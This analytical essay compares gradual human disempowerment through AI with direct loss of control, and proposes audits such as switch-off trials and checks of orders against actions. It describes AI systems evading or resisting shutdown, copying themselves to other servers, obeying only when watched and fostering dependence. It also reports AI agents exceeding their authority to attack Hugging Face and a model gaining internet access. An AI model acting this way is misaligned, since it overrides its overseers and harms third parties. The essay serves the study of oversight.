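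The two cases do support the claim that the value of a legal title depends on the people or institutions that enforce it. A shareholder receives her dividend because courts and police would act if the company withheld it. If AI systems did the work of those courts and police, her claim would depend on whoever directed the systems. Ownership could then preserve influence for the few people with authority over the state, but it would do so for others only as long as those few chose to respect it. While they did, the shareholder would be well off but still dominated in Pettit's sense.

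### Votes, culture and the force behind them

The third step concerns influence that people use deliberately. Voting would probably stay legal, but leaders could find it easier to ignore the result. When a defeated leader refuses to leave office today, civil servants can stop carrying out his orders, soldiers can stay in their barracks and workers can strike. He can ignore these refusals more easily if he doesn't need anyone's work. Zvi thinks this ability to resist matters more than the link between taxes and representation, since ordinary voters already have little sway. Gilens and Page's disputed findings on American policy give some support to his claim about voters.

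People could also keep their votes but lose the ability to use them well. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Citizens would then be voting for representatives who understood less and less of the laws they passed. This worry would apply even to a state that still needed people, if it relied heavily on human workers but had automated its ministries first.

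The argument also applies to culture. Until now, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children tended to die out or lose ground to neighbours, so the ideas that survived were compatible with keeping people alive and productive. If AI does the work, a society could adopt ideas that are terrible for people and still prosper. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this but notes that people would remain the audience, with money to spend, even if AI systems produced most films, news and arguments. People who consumed harmful things would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

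That correction works only if people can see the harm. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that had the potential to disempower them, which suggests that they don't always notice. The notes also describe a world where people prefer not to notice. Competition there rewards people who hand control to AI systems with worthless aims, and people adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that an AI's wishes deserve respect whatever they are. Truthful assistants are still for sale, but most customers choose ones that play down the danger. The notes describe this version as more convincing than expected, but it is still a story, and nobody has shown how strong its pressures would be.

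### Whether losses feed on one another

Suppose voters noticed that automation was weakening workers and tried to protect them by law. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that gain from automation to lobby, and their lobbying might weaken the law. The companies would then make more profit, which would pay for more lobbying. Any institution that people might use to rescue another would itself be under pressure.

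The losses in such a loop can level off. Say a 10-point loss of influence in the economy causes a 5-point loss in politics, which causes another 2.5-point loss in the economy, and so on, with each loss half the size of the one before. The total approaches 20 points. If each loss caused another at least as large, there would be no such limit. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think the loops exist, but they don't measure how strong the loops are. The fourth step leads to near-total disempowerment only if the loops are strong or the initial losses are already large.

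Economic losses might also lead people to use their political influence. If companies dismissed their workers, for example, voters might elect a government that taxed automation. Whether that response came in time would depend on how much political influence people still had when they noticed what was happening.

The fifth step also depends on this question of timing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem for later, because a slow loss gives people time to understand it, and if everyone were losing, everyone would have a strong incentive to fix it. Zvi distinguishes the moment when people suffer the worst consequences from the earlier point after which they have no realistic way out. He quotes a forecast by the researcher known as davidad that an irrecoverable loss of control could come in 1 to 5 years, while extinction would take 10 to 20. The forecast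 is one person's guess, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. The change at the office with one remaining assessor became hard to reverse when the office let the other 29 go, and families might not have noticed any difference for years.

Calling the loss *permanent* is a much stronger claim, because it means that no later generation, political movement or breakdown of the AI systems would ever give people a chance to reverse it. The history of monarchies and empires gives little reason to believe this, although those rulers all needed human soldiers and officials to govern.

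### If every AI system served its user faithfully

Greenblatt's main objection, made in comments on the paper's Alignment Forum post, assumes that developers can make an AI system do what its user intends with little extra expense or loss of performance (a low *alignment tax*). He argued that people could then ask their AI systems where a policy or a way of running a company was leading. If the answer was that people would lose all power, they would choose something else. They could also have AI representatives manage their property and argue for their interests.

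Greenblatt's objection relies on self-interest, not on generosity or worldwide agreement. Shareholders don't want to lose their companies and ministers don't want to lose their ministries, so both have reason to keep an AI system that tells them the truth. If some organisations drifted out of human control anyway, everyone else could use the courts against them. He accepts that power might end up in very few hands, and he worries about people using AI to seize it. He also thinks many people might die from conflict or new weapons. But he expects that some humans would still be in charge.

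*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that it is hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would all let themselves be sidelined if truthful advisers were warning them. Cooperation is easier for them because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. The notes offer a guess that total human disempowerment with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

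The notes also question whether AI systems could remain in a halfway state, aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to look after people's interests. The argument for gradual disempowerment is most distinctive in that state. Developers would presumably set millions of very capable systems to work on improving alignment. If those systems were fairly faithful, they might soon make their successors more so. If they sabotaged the work, the problem would be direct loss of control rather than gradual disempowerment.

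### The reply from competition

Kulveit answered that most AI systems serve companies and governments, not individual people. A chief executive or prime minister already spends much of her time doing what her institution requires, and she often comes to believe in it. An AI system faithful to the institution might help it grow in ways that harm everyone inside it, including her. Kulveit imagined a citizen whose honest assistant tells him that he is losing power and that only a massive government reform would help. The assistant adds that it can't advise him on how to bring about the reform because doing so would be illegal.

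Duvenaud conceded part of Greenblatt's objection, agreeing that an AI system that was really on someone's side would try to help them escape a destructive race. But he doubted whether it could do so without too much sacrifice. He asked whether several local powers in an arms race would stop if each had a brilliant AI diplomat. They might sign a treaty, or the diplomats might find new ways to threaten one another while the weaker powers refused any complicated deal for fear of losing out later. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes more intelligent at once.

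The ten cities that stopped training assessors show how the answer could go either way. A warning from a faithful adviser wouldn't be enough, since each city would still save money by letting the others do the training. But the ten advisers could quickly draft a contract for a shared training school, and the ten councils could probably be persuaded to sign it. Ten thousand companies in rival countries would find such an agreement much harder to reach.

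One of Greenblatt's opponents imagined a contest between two teams of humans and AI systems in which only the stronger team survives. The first team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. The first team should win because it has fewer constraints, but its humans may no longer be in charge of it.

Greenblatt changed the contest to one between two AI companies, only one of which cares about keeping humans in control. That company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, and it spends one month making its AI systems faithful. After that delay, it is still ahead in only a third of cases. If its efforts succeed half the time, it wins with faithful AI in a sixth of cases, compared with half if there were no delay or risk of failure. Greenblatt regards this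 as a serious loss, but he thinks it happens once, from failing at alignment in a rush, rather than gradually.

A one-time loss of resources harms a company's long-run position much less than slower growth every year. Suppose two companies start out equal. If the more careful one gives up a third of its resources at the start and both then grow at the same rate, it permanently keeps 40% of their combined resources. If it gives up nothing at the start but grows by 25% a year while its rival grows by 30%, its share falls to about 31% after 20 years and 2% after 100. Keeping people involved looks likely to slow growth every year if they have to approve decisions, since they would always be slower than the machines. It looks more like a one-time loss if faithful AI systems can run the company for them.

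Some institutions also face less competition than others. A welfare office that keeps ten assessors won't go out of business because a neighbouring city processes claims more cheaply. Its taxpayers will pay more, and they can decide whether that is worthwhile. An army or a chip manufacturer may not have that choice. Step two is therefore more convincing for armies and exporters than for public services. If a city loses its assessors, the only cause may be its own decision to cut the budget.

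Even if faithful AI is possible, ordinary people need access to it. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposed that governments make AI developers open their models to outside firms, which could adapt them to each user's interests. A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* wanted the government to assign every citizen an equally powerful representative and have them debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. Otherwise rich people could buy better representation. Both proposals need a government still willing to act for its citizens, so a country would have to adopt them before its citizens lost their leverage.

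Greenblatt's objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose influence, but it offers less reassurance to a family facing eviction. If the city's leaders have an AI system that faithfully obeys only them, the family can be as unable to influence the eviction decision as if nobody were in charge.

### Why people might fight back

Jedlička's critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) doesn't depend on how faithful AI systems become. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, treat the public as onlookers. In their scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster with little resistance. He considers this unlikely, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise in response.

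Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rural workers attacked threshing machines. In 2023, screenwriters in the United States went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. He points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations were. People also tend to push back when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom, a response psychologists call *reactance*. Others may grow attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their income, and Jedlička imagines these "AI-loyalists" in open political conflict with movements to restrict AI.

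Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, while the United States has relied mainly on voluntary measures. AI is likely to spread through these societies at different speeds and with different results. The expectation of powerful AI could also change events before the technology arrives, an effect he calls a *social singularity*. If warnings about disempowerment lead people to prevent it, the predicted outcome will not occur.

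Kulveit and colleagues think automated security forces could contain a revolt. Jedlička is right, though, that they say little about the period before that is possible, when people still have leverage and a reason to use it.

His examples show why that period matters. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios needed scripts. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had much less success, and Jedlička notes that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived. A worker can strike to keep a job, but after a machine has taken it she has no labour left to withhold. She can still vote, protest or sabotage the machine. So the history of resistance gives good reason to expect that people would fight, but less reason to expect that they would win if they started late.

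Jedlička accepts much of this. He concedes that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that some paths may end in disempowerment. His critique makes a smooth, worldwide and unopposed decline less plausible, but it leaves open how the conflict would end. If a government crushed a revolt against automation, it would be overriding people deliberately, so their disempowerment would not result from loss of relevance alone.

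### What would refute each step

The five steps don't have equal support, and observations over the coming years could weaken any of them.

| Step | Support so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Disputed statistics on oil states | Governments that gain large revenues without taxing people keep following public opinion for decades |
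| AI reduces the need for people | A falling labour share, mostly from before current AI | AI does most tasks in an industry, yet a strike there still stops production |
| Votes and complaints then lose force | Analogies with aristocrats and kings | Places where few people work still vote governments out and get different policies |
| Losses reinforce one another | Plausible mechanisms whose strength nobody has measured | Losing influence in one area regularly leads to reforms that restore it elsewhere |
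| The loss becomes permanent | Argument alone | Heavily automated institutions go back to human decisions when people ask for it |

Greenblatt's objection could also be wrong. Strong evidence against it would be leaders with truthful AI advisers who understood that a race was reducing their own power and wanted to stop, but still couldn't agree on how. Weaker evidence would be leaders choosing an adviser that flattered them when they could have had a truthful one.

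## Evidence that would tell the two kinds of loss apart

Suppose an auditor finds that most families with irregular earnings who apply to the welfare office lose their homes, although nearly all its officials think they should get support. What the office does no longer follows what its people want. At least four explanations would fit:

- *Loss of relevance*: officials overturn the refusals and the system accepts every correction, but the money arrives after the eviction.
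- *Direct loss of control*: officials overturn the refusals and the system sends the refusal letters anyway.
- *Control by a few people*: the city's finance director had the supplier add a spending ceiling, and the system faithfully refuses families to stay under it.
- *Reversible delegation*: the council told officials to leave these files to the system until a court rules on what counts as earnings, and they could take the files back on Monday.

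The explanations differ in what the auditor should expect to find:

| | Loss of relevance | Direct loss of control | Control by a few people | Reversible delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people give orders? | Fewer over time, or too late | Yes | The few do, and other people's orders don't count | Rarely, by choice |
| Does the system carry them out? | Yes, but the outcome stays the same | No, or only when someone is checking | It carries out the orders of the few | Yes, and the outcome changes |
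| Does anyone or anything hide what is happening? | Not usually | Often | Often, especially who set the objectives | No |
| Who gains? | Perhaps nobody, or whoever saves money | Usually no person | The few | The people who delegated |
| How fast does it happen? | Usually over years | Within hours or over years | As fast as the few can get access | As fast as people choose |
| What happens when people try to take decisions back? | Nobody stops them, but they may lack the skill, money or time | The system evades or resists them | The few refuse, and the system obeys the few | They succeed, at a price they expected |

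Speed is the least useful row because either kind of loss can be fast or slow. A system could disobey slightly more each year, and an office could lose its last assessors in one round of redundancies. Writers often contrast a gradual loss of influence with a sudden takeover, but *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists fast or slow, active or passive, and intended or unintended as separate ways of sorting these losses. The last row is the most useful, but it provides evidence only if somebody tries what it describes.

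### Changing what people ask for

An auditor can run Dahl's comparison as an experiment. The auditor submits 100 fictitious applications that the system recommends refusing. Officials overturn a random half of the refusals and sign the rest. The auditor then follows every file through to the payment stage.

If the overturned files lead to payments and the others don't, officials still have influence over payments. The system isn't openly overriding them, and no ceiling is currently blocking them. But fictitious families can't lose their homes, so the auditor has to study the delay on real ones. The office can't refuse real families at random, but if it can pay only some corrected claims on the same day, it could choose those by lottery. Suppose 120 of the 150 families paid the same day keep their homes, but only 15 of the 150 who wait the usual three weeks do. Officials would then have almost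 no influence over evictions at the usual speed because of the delay.

If overturning a refusal doesn't lead to a payment, the auditor can rule out reversible delegation but little else, because a disobedient system, a spending ceiling and an unconnected button would all produce the same result.

A good result can also mislead. A system might recognise test files and obey only on those. The ceiling might take effect only in autumn, when the budget runs low, so a test in January would miss it. The experiment also measures only the officials' influence. To learn whether anybody outside the office has influence, the auditor would need a separate experiment using council instructions or residents' petitions.

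### Working without the system

An official who can overturn one refusal may still be unable to take over all the files. The office could test this by switching the system off in one district for two weeks. Suppose the district receives 60 applications a day and has two assessors who can each decide 20. After ten working days, 200 files are waiting. If the assessors' decisions are sound, the city can take the work back by hiring one more assessor, so this is a case of reversible delegation.

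The trial could fail in several ways, each suggesting a different cause. If nobody can assess a claim, the office depends on the system, but nothing is opposing the office. If refusal letters keep going out after the switch-off, the system may be evading the order. If the finance director cancels the trial on its second day, the auditor should ask what she stood to lose if it continued.

A failed trial can make the loss look worse than it is. *AI Debris* (2026), an account of what failed AI systems leave behind, points out that organisations often expect human ability to return once they remove a system. They may instead lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own decisions. Confidence might return within weeks, so a second trial could go much better.

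A successful trial can also be too reassuring. If the district knew the date in advance, it could have borrowed assessors from its neighbours, which wouldn't be possible if every district switched off at once. Two weeks may be too short for a rare, difficult kind of claim to come up. If the assessors reach the same decisions as the system did, they may agree with it or may be copying its past decisions. Neither would show that they are irrelevant, since the trial tests whether they can decide.

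### Comparing orders with actions

The auditor could also check each order against what happened next. The method behind *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* treats an organisation as a control structure and looks for where control fails, such as the person giving the order, the means of carrying it out, the information coming back, or a delay between them. An official's correction might be lost between the decision record and the letter, or between the letter and the payment.

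A mismatch is the clearest sign of a direct loss of control, but ordinary faults also cause mismatches. One way to distinguish the two causes is to repair the apparent fault and keep watching. A faulty connection either stays fixed or breaks again in much the same way. If corrections fail somewhere new after each repair, something or someone is probably working against the repairs.

If the system's actions match the orders in the log, it isn't disobeying any of those orders. But the same match can occur under loss of relevance, control by a few people or reversible delegation.

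The log may be wrong, particularly if the system writes it, so the auditor should compare it with bank statements and the letters families received. A model's written reasoning isn't a safe substitute, because research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual goals (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Outside inspectors may help. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research records of its interventions, so that Apollo can assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

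The office should also make sure it can stop the system without using the system's own screen. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and AI agents, found that people who regained control generally did so from outside, through an administrator, a second device or, in one case, police entering a flat.

### Finding out who set the objectives

A system that obeys the finance director perfectly will look disobedient to everyone else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that human misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that control is relative to who holds it, so one group may control a situation that another has lost control of.

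To look for such a group, the auditor can ask who wrote the system's instructions, who approved the latest change and who could change them now. If the answers lead to the finance director, the auditor can ask her to raise the ceiling on some test files. If refusals fall, she has the influence that the officials lack. If they don't, her ceiling may have as little effect as the officials' signatures, and she may not have known that either.

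The auditor might also find that nobody chose to refuse people with irregular earnings. The system could have learned the rule from ten years of old decisions, or the supplier might have left a default setting in place. Either finding would be evidence against control by a few people. It would also be evidence for loss of relevance if officials could have the rule changed but no longer notice that it exists. If the system restored the rule after they changed it, the auditor would have found a direct loss of control.

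Paper trails are unreliable evidence of who controls a system. Somebody signed nearly every contract, but an old signature doesn't prove present control. The finance director may like the low spending without having caused it, in which case she is lucky in Barry's sense. People who deliberately use a system to get their way may give their instructions by telephone and leave no document. Whether the suspected controller can change something when asked is therefore better evidence than a document with her name on it.

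Suppose the welfare office runs all four tests. Overturned test files lead to payments, the log matches the bank statements, two assessors can handle two thirds of a district's files, and the three-week delay dates from when the office posted cheques. Most families who wait still lose their homes. That would be a loss of relevance that RAND's coalition metrics would not have detected, and the city could reverse it with faster payments and more assessors.

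### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 looks quite different. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, went beyond their authority and attacked Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July.

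On most rows of the table, this was a direct loss of control. OpenAI had set limits and the agents got round them, and no person seems to have gained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models, and says the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Forlini reports that the agents had been coordinating for months, apparently without OpenAI knowing. That shows that staff didn't see what the agents were doing, but not that the agents tried to hide it.

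When people tried to take back control, they largely succeeded. OpenAI halted research in which models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted it case by case (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for the pause, which was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

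EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors caught a research model gaining limited internet access. The company now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

The incident shows that people still had a good deal of control over OpenAI's agents once they knew what was happening. Chin and colleagues argue that an organisation can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. This roughly describes OpenAI, which lost control of particular agents but could still decide whether its research went on. Hugging Face was in a worse position because it couldn't pause another company's agents.

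The recovery is limited evidence. A 35-second stop wouldn't have helped during the days before anyone noticed the attack. The new procedures are meant to shorten that period. Monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff must pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. These are the company's own accounts of its safeguards. Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those somebody detected. California has sued OpenAI over about 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says show a "loss of control", but no court has tested that claim yet.

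Most importantly, OpenAI could stop the agents without doing serious harm. The pause delayed research and cost money, but no family was relying on the agents to approve help with its rent. If the same agents had been running every welfare office in a country, the order to halt might have worked just as well technically, but ministers would have been much slower to give it.

### Why a loss might become permanent

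A loss of influence is permanent only if every attempt to recover from it fails or nobody can make one. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Recovery can fail because AI systems refuse to give way, but it can also fail without any opposition from AI, because people have lost the skill, because it costs too much or because they can't coordinate.

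People can lose skills through a series of sensible decisions. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between what a person can do, how much she relies on AI and how much work she actually hands over. When she hands over work, she gets less practice and becomes slower or worse at working alone, which makes handing over more look attractive. Each decision to delegate can be right given her abilities at the time and still widen the skill gap that leads to the next one. According to the paper, delegating more is still sometimes worthwhile, if it frees people to learn something more valuable.

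*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which this process becomes practically irreversible. A society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it, because people in the model relearn more slowly the less skill they have left. In a simpler calculation, if an office's skill grows by 10% of its current level each month, one with half its old skill recovers in a little over seven months, one with 1% left needs about four years, and one with none left never recovers.

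The model's figure of centuries depends heavily on the assumption that an office's skill grows only from what its own staff remember. A real office can also hire a retired assessor, read old case files or send trainees to another city. It could even learn from the AI system, if the system is still there and still accurate. The model is more convincing for a skill that has vanished everywhere at once.

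Cost can block recovery even if the skill survives. A city will probably find the money for one more assessor in each district, but if it needs hundreds, it may decide every year that it can't afford them yet. Its records wouldn't show the year the decision became final.

Coordination failure is similar, except that the disadvantage of stopping depends on what others do. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. That disadvantage didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing for eleven days, but it might prevent a pause of a year.

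Refusal is different because the system itself acts to block human control. The disobedient welfare system that left a copy of its routine on another server would still be a problem even if the office had enough assessors and money and every other city agreed.

An auditor can find out which obstacle matters by removing them one at a time. If the office recovers when a neighbouring city lends it 20 experienced assessors, it lacked skill. If a grant is enough, it lacked money. If ten cities all take work back once they sign a joint contract to do so, each had been waiting for the others. If the auditor has removed all three obstacles and still can't get decisions back, that is good evidence of refusal by an AI system or by people who benefit from it.

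### How one kind of loss can hide or become the other

An office that never gives a contrary order can't learn whether its system would obey one. Loss of relevance can therefore hide the fact that a system would resist, perhaps until the office tries to take its decisions back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related worry that small reductions in human control of armies might go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority. It suggests repeated measurements over time. To show whether a system would obey, those measurements would need to include some real orders to stop.

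Inattention can also give disobedience time to grow. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered highest-risk. The agents began coordinating in less closely watched work, where they didn't have to defeat oversight, and a direct loss of control followed.

The remedy could cause the opposite change. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. That may be the only way to watch so many agents. But people who once investigated incidents might then spend their days clearing alerts they can't assess, much as the welfare official signs her files.

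Under OpenAI's new safeguards, EconoTimes reports, the monitoring system automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. The welfare office has no such automatic stop, so a refusal goes ahead even if the official signs it without reading. The office could make inattention safer by giving families temporary support unless an official has confirmed the refusal with a written reason. An inattentive official would then cost the city money rather than leave a family without a home, which would at least give the city a reason to notice. Officials might still write empty reasons, so the office would need to check them with planted errors.

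Some cases are hard to place on either side. OpenAI has warned that even a system built to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Such a system might carry out every order while people no longer knew which orders to give. By the definitions used here, that is a loss of relevance, because nothing opposes the people giving the orders. A case closer to the line is an AI adviser that has learned to make people dependent on it because dependence earns approval. It breaks no order, but if an official tried to become more independent, it would probably work harder to keep her dependent.

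How the obstacle responds to more effort suggests a way to tell the two kinds of loss apart. If the office doubles its training budget, a shortage of skill shrinks faster, but an opponent adapts, so doubling the effort may bring little or no progress. The difference in kind is whether the obstacle adapts in order to keep people out, though a given case may contain some of each. This is separate from how much influence people have lost and how hard it would be to regain, which are matters of degree. For example, a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions has disobeyed but done almost no harm, while a perfectly obedient system could leave a whole country unable to govern itself.

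### Whether the distinction changes the remedy

Some remedies work against only one kind of loss. Quicker payments help when corrections come late, and tighter limits on access help when a system disobeys instructions. If the finance director is behind the refusals, a more obedient system would only serve her better. The families need a court, an election or a rule that makes her publish the ceiling.

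Other remedies help in more than one case. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes control as the ability to limit what an agent will do, stop it while it acts and reverse what it did afterwards. It argues that an operation can be reversed only if it was designed to preserve what is needed to reverse it. An eviction is hard to undo, so the office could hold every refusal for two weeks before telling the landlord. The delay would give officials time to correct an honest mistake and technicians time to catch a disobedient system.

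Keeping people able to do the work is useful in every case, because an office that can decide its own files can recover from a loss of relevance and can also keep working if it has to switch off a system that disobeys. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving people some tasks that an AI would otherwise do, and accepting minor inefficiencies, just to maintain their skills. In *The enrichment paradox*'s model, reserving a fifth of tasks for people working without AI preserves 92% more skill when AI is very capable. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, so no office should plan around it, but the reason for maintaining skills doesn't depend on the exact number.

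An auditor who can't yet tell which explanation is right should decide what to do first by comparing the harm each wrong guess could do. If the system is disobeying orders and she blames a slow payments department, she may spend two years training assessors while the system copies itself to more servers. Blaming the system when the department is just slow could mean buying monitoring software while families go on losing their homes. She should check for disobedience immediately by comparing orders with bank statements, which takes days. The office should start training assessors without waiting for the result, because training takes years.
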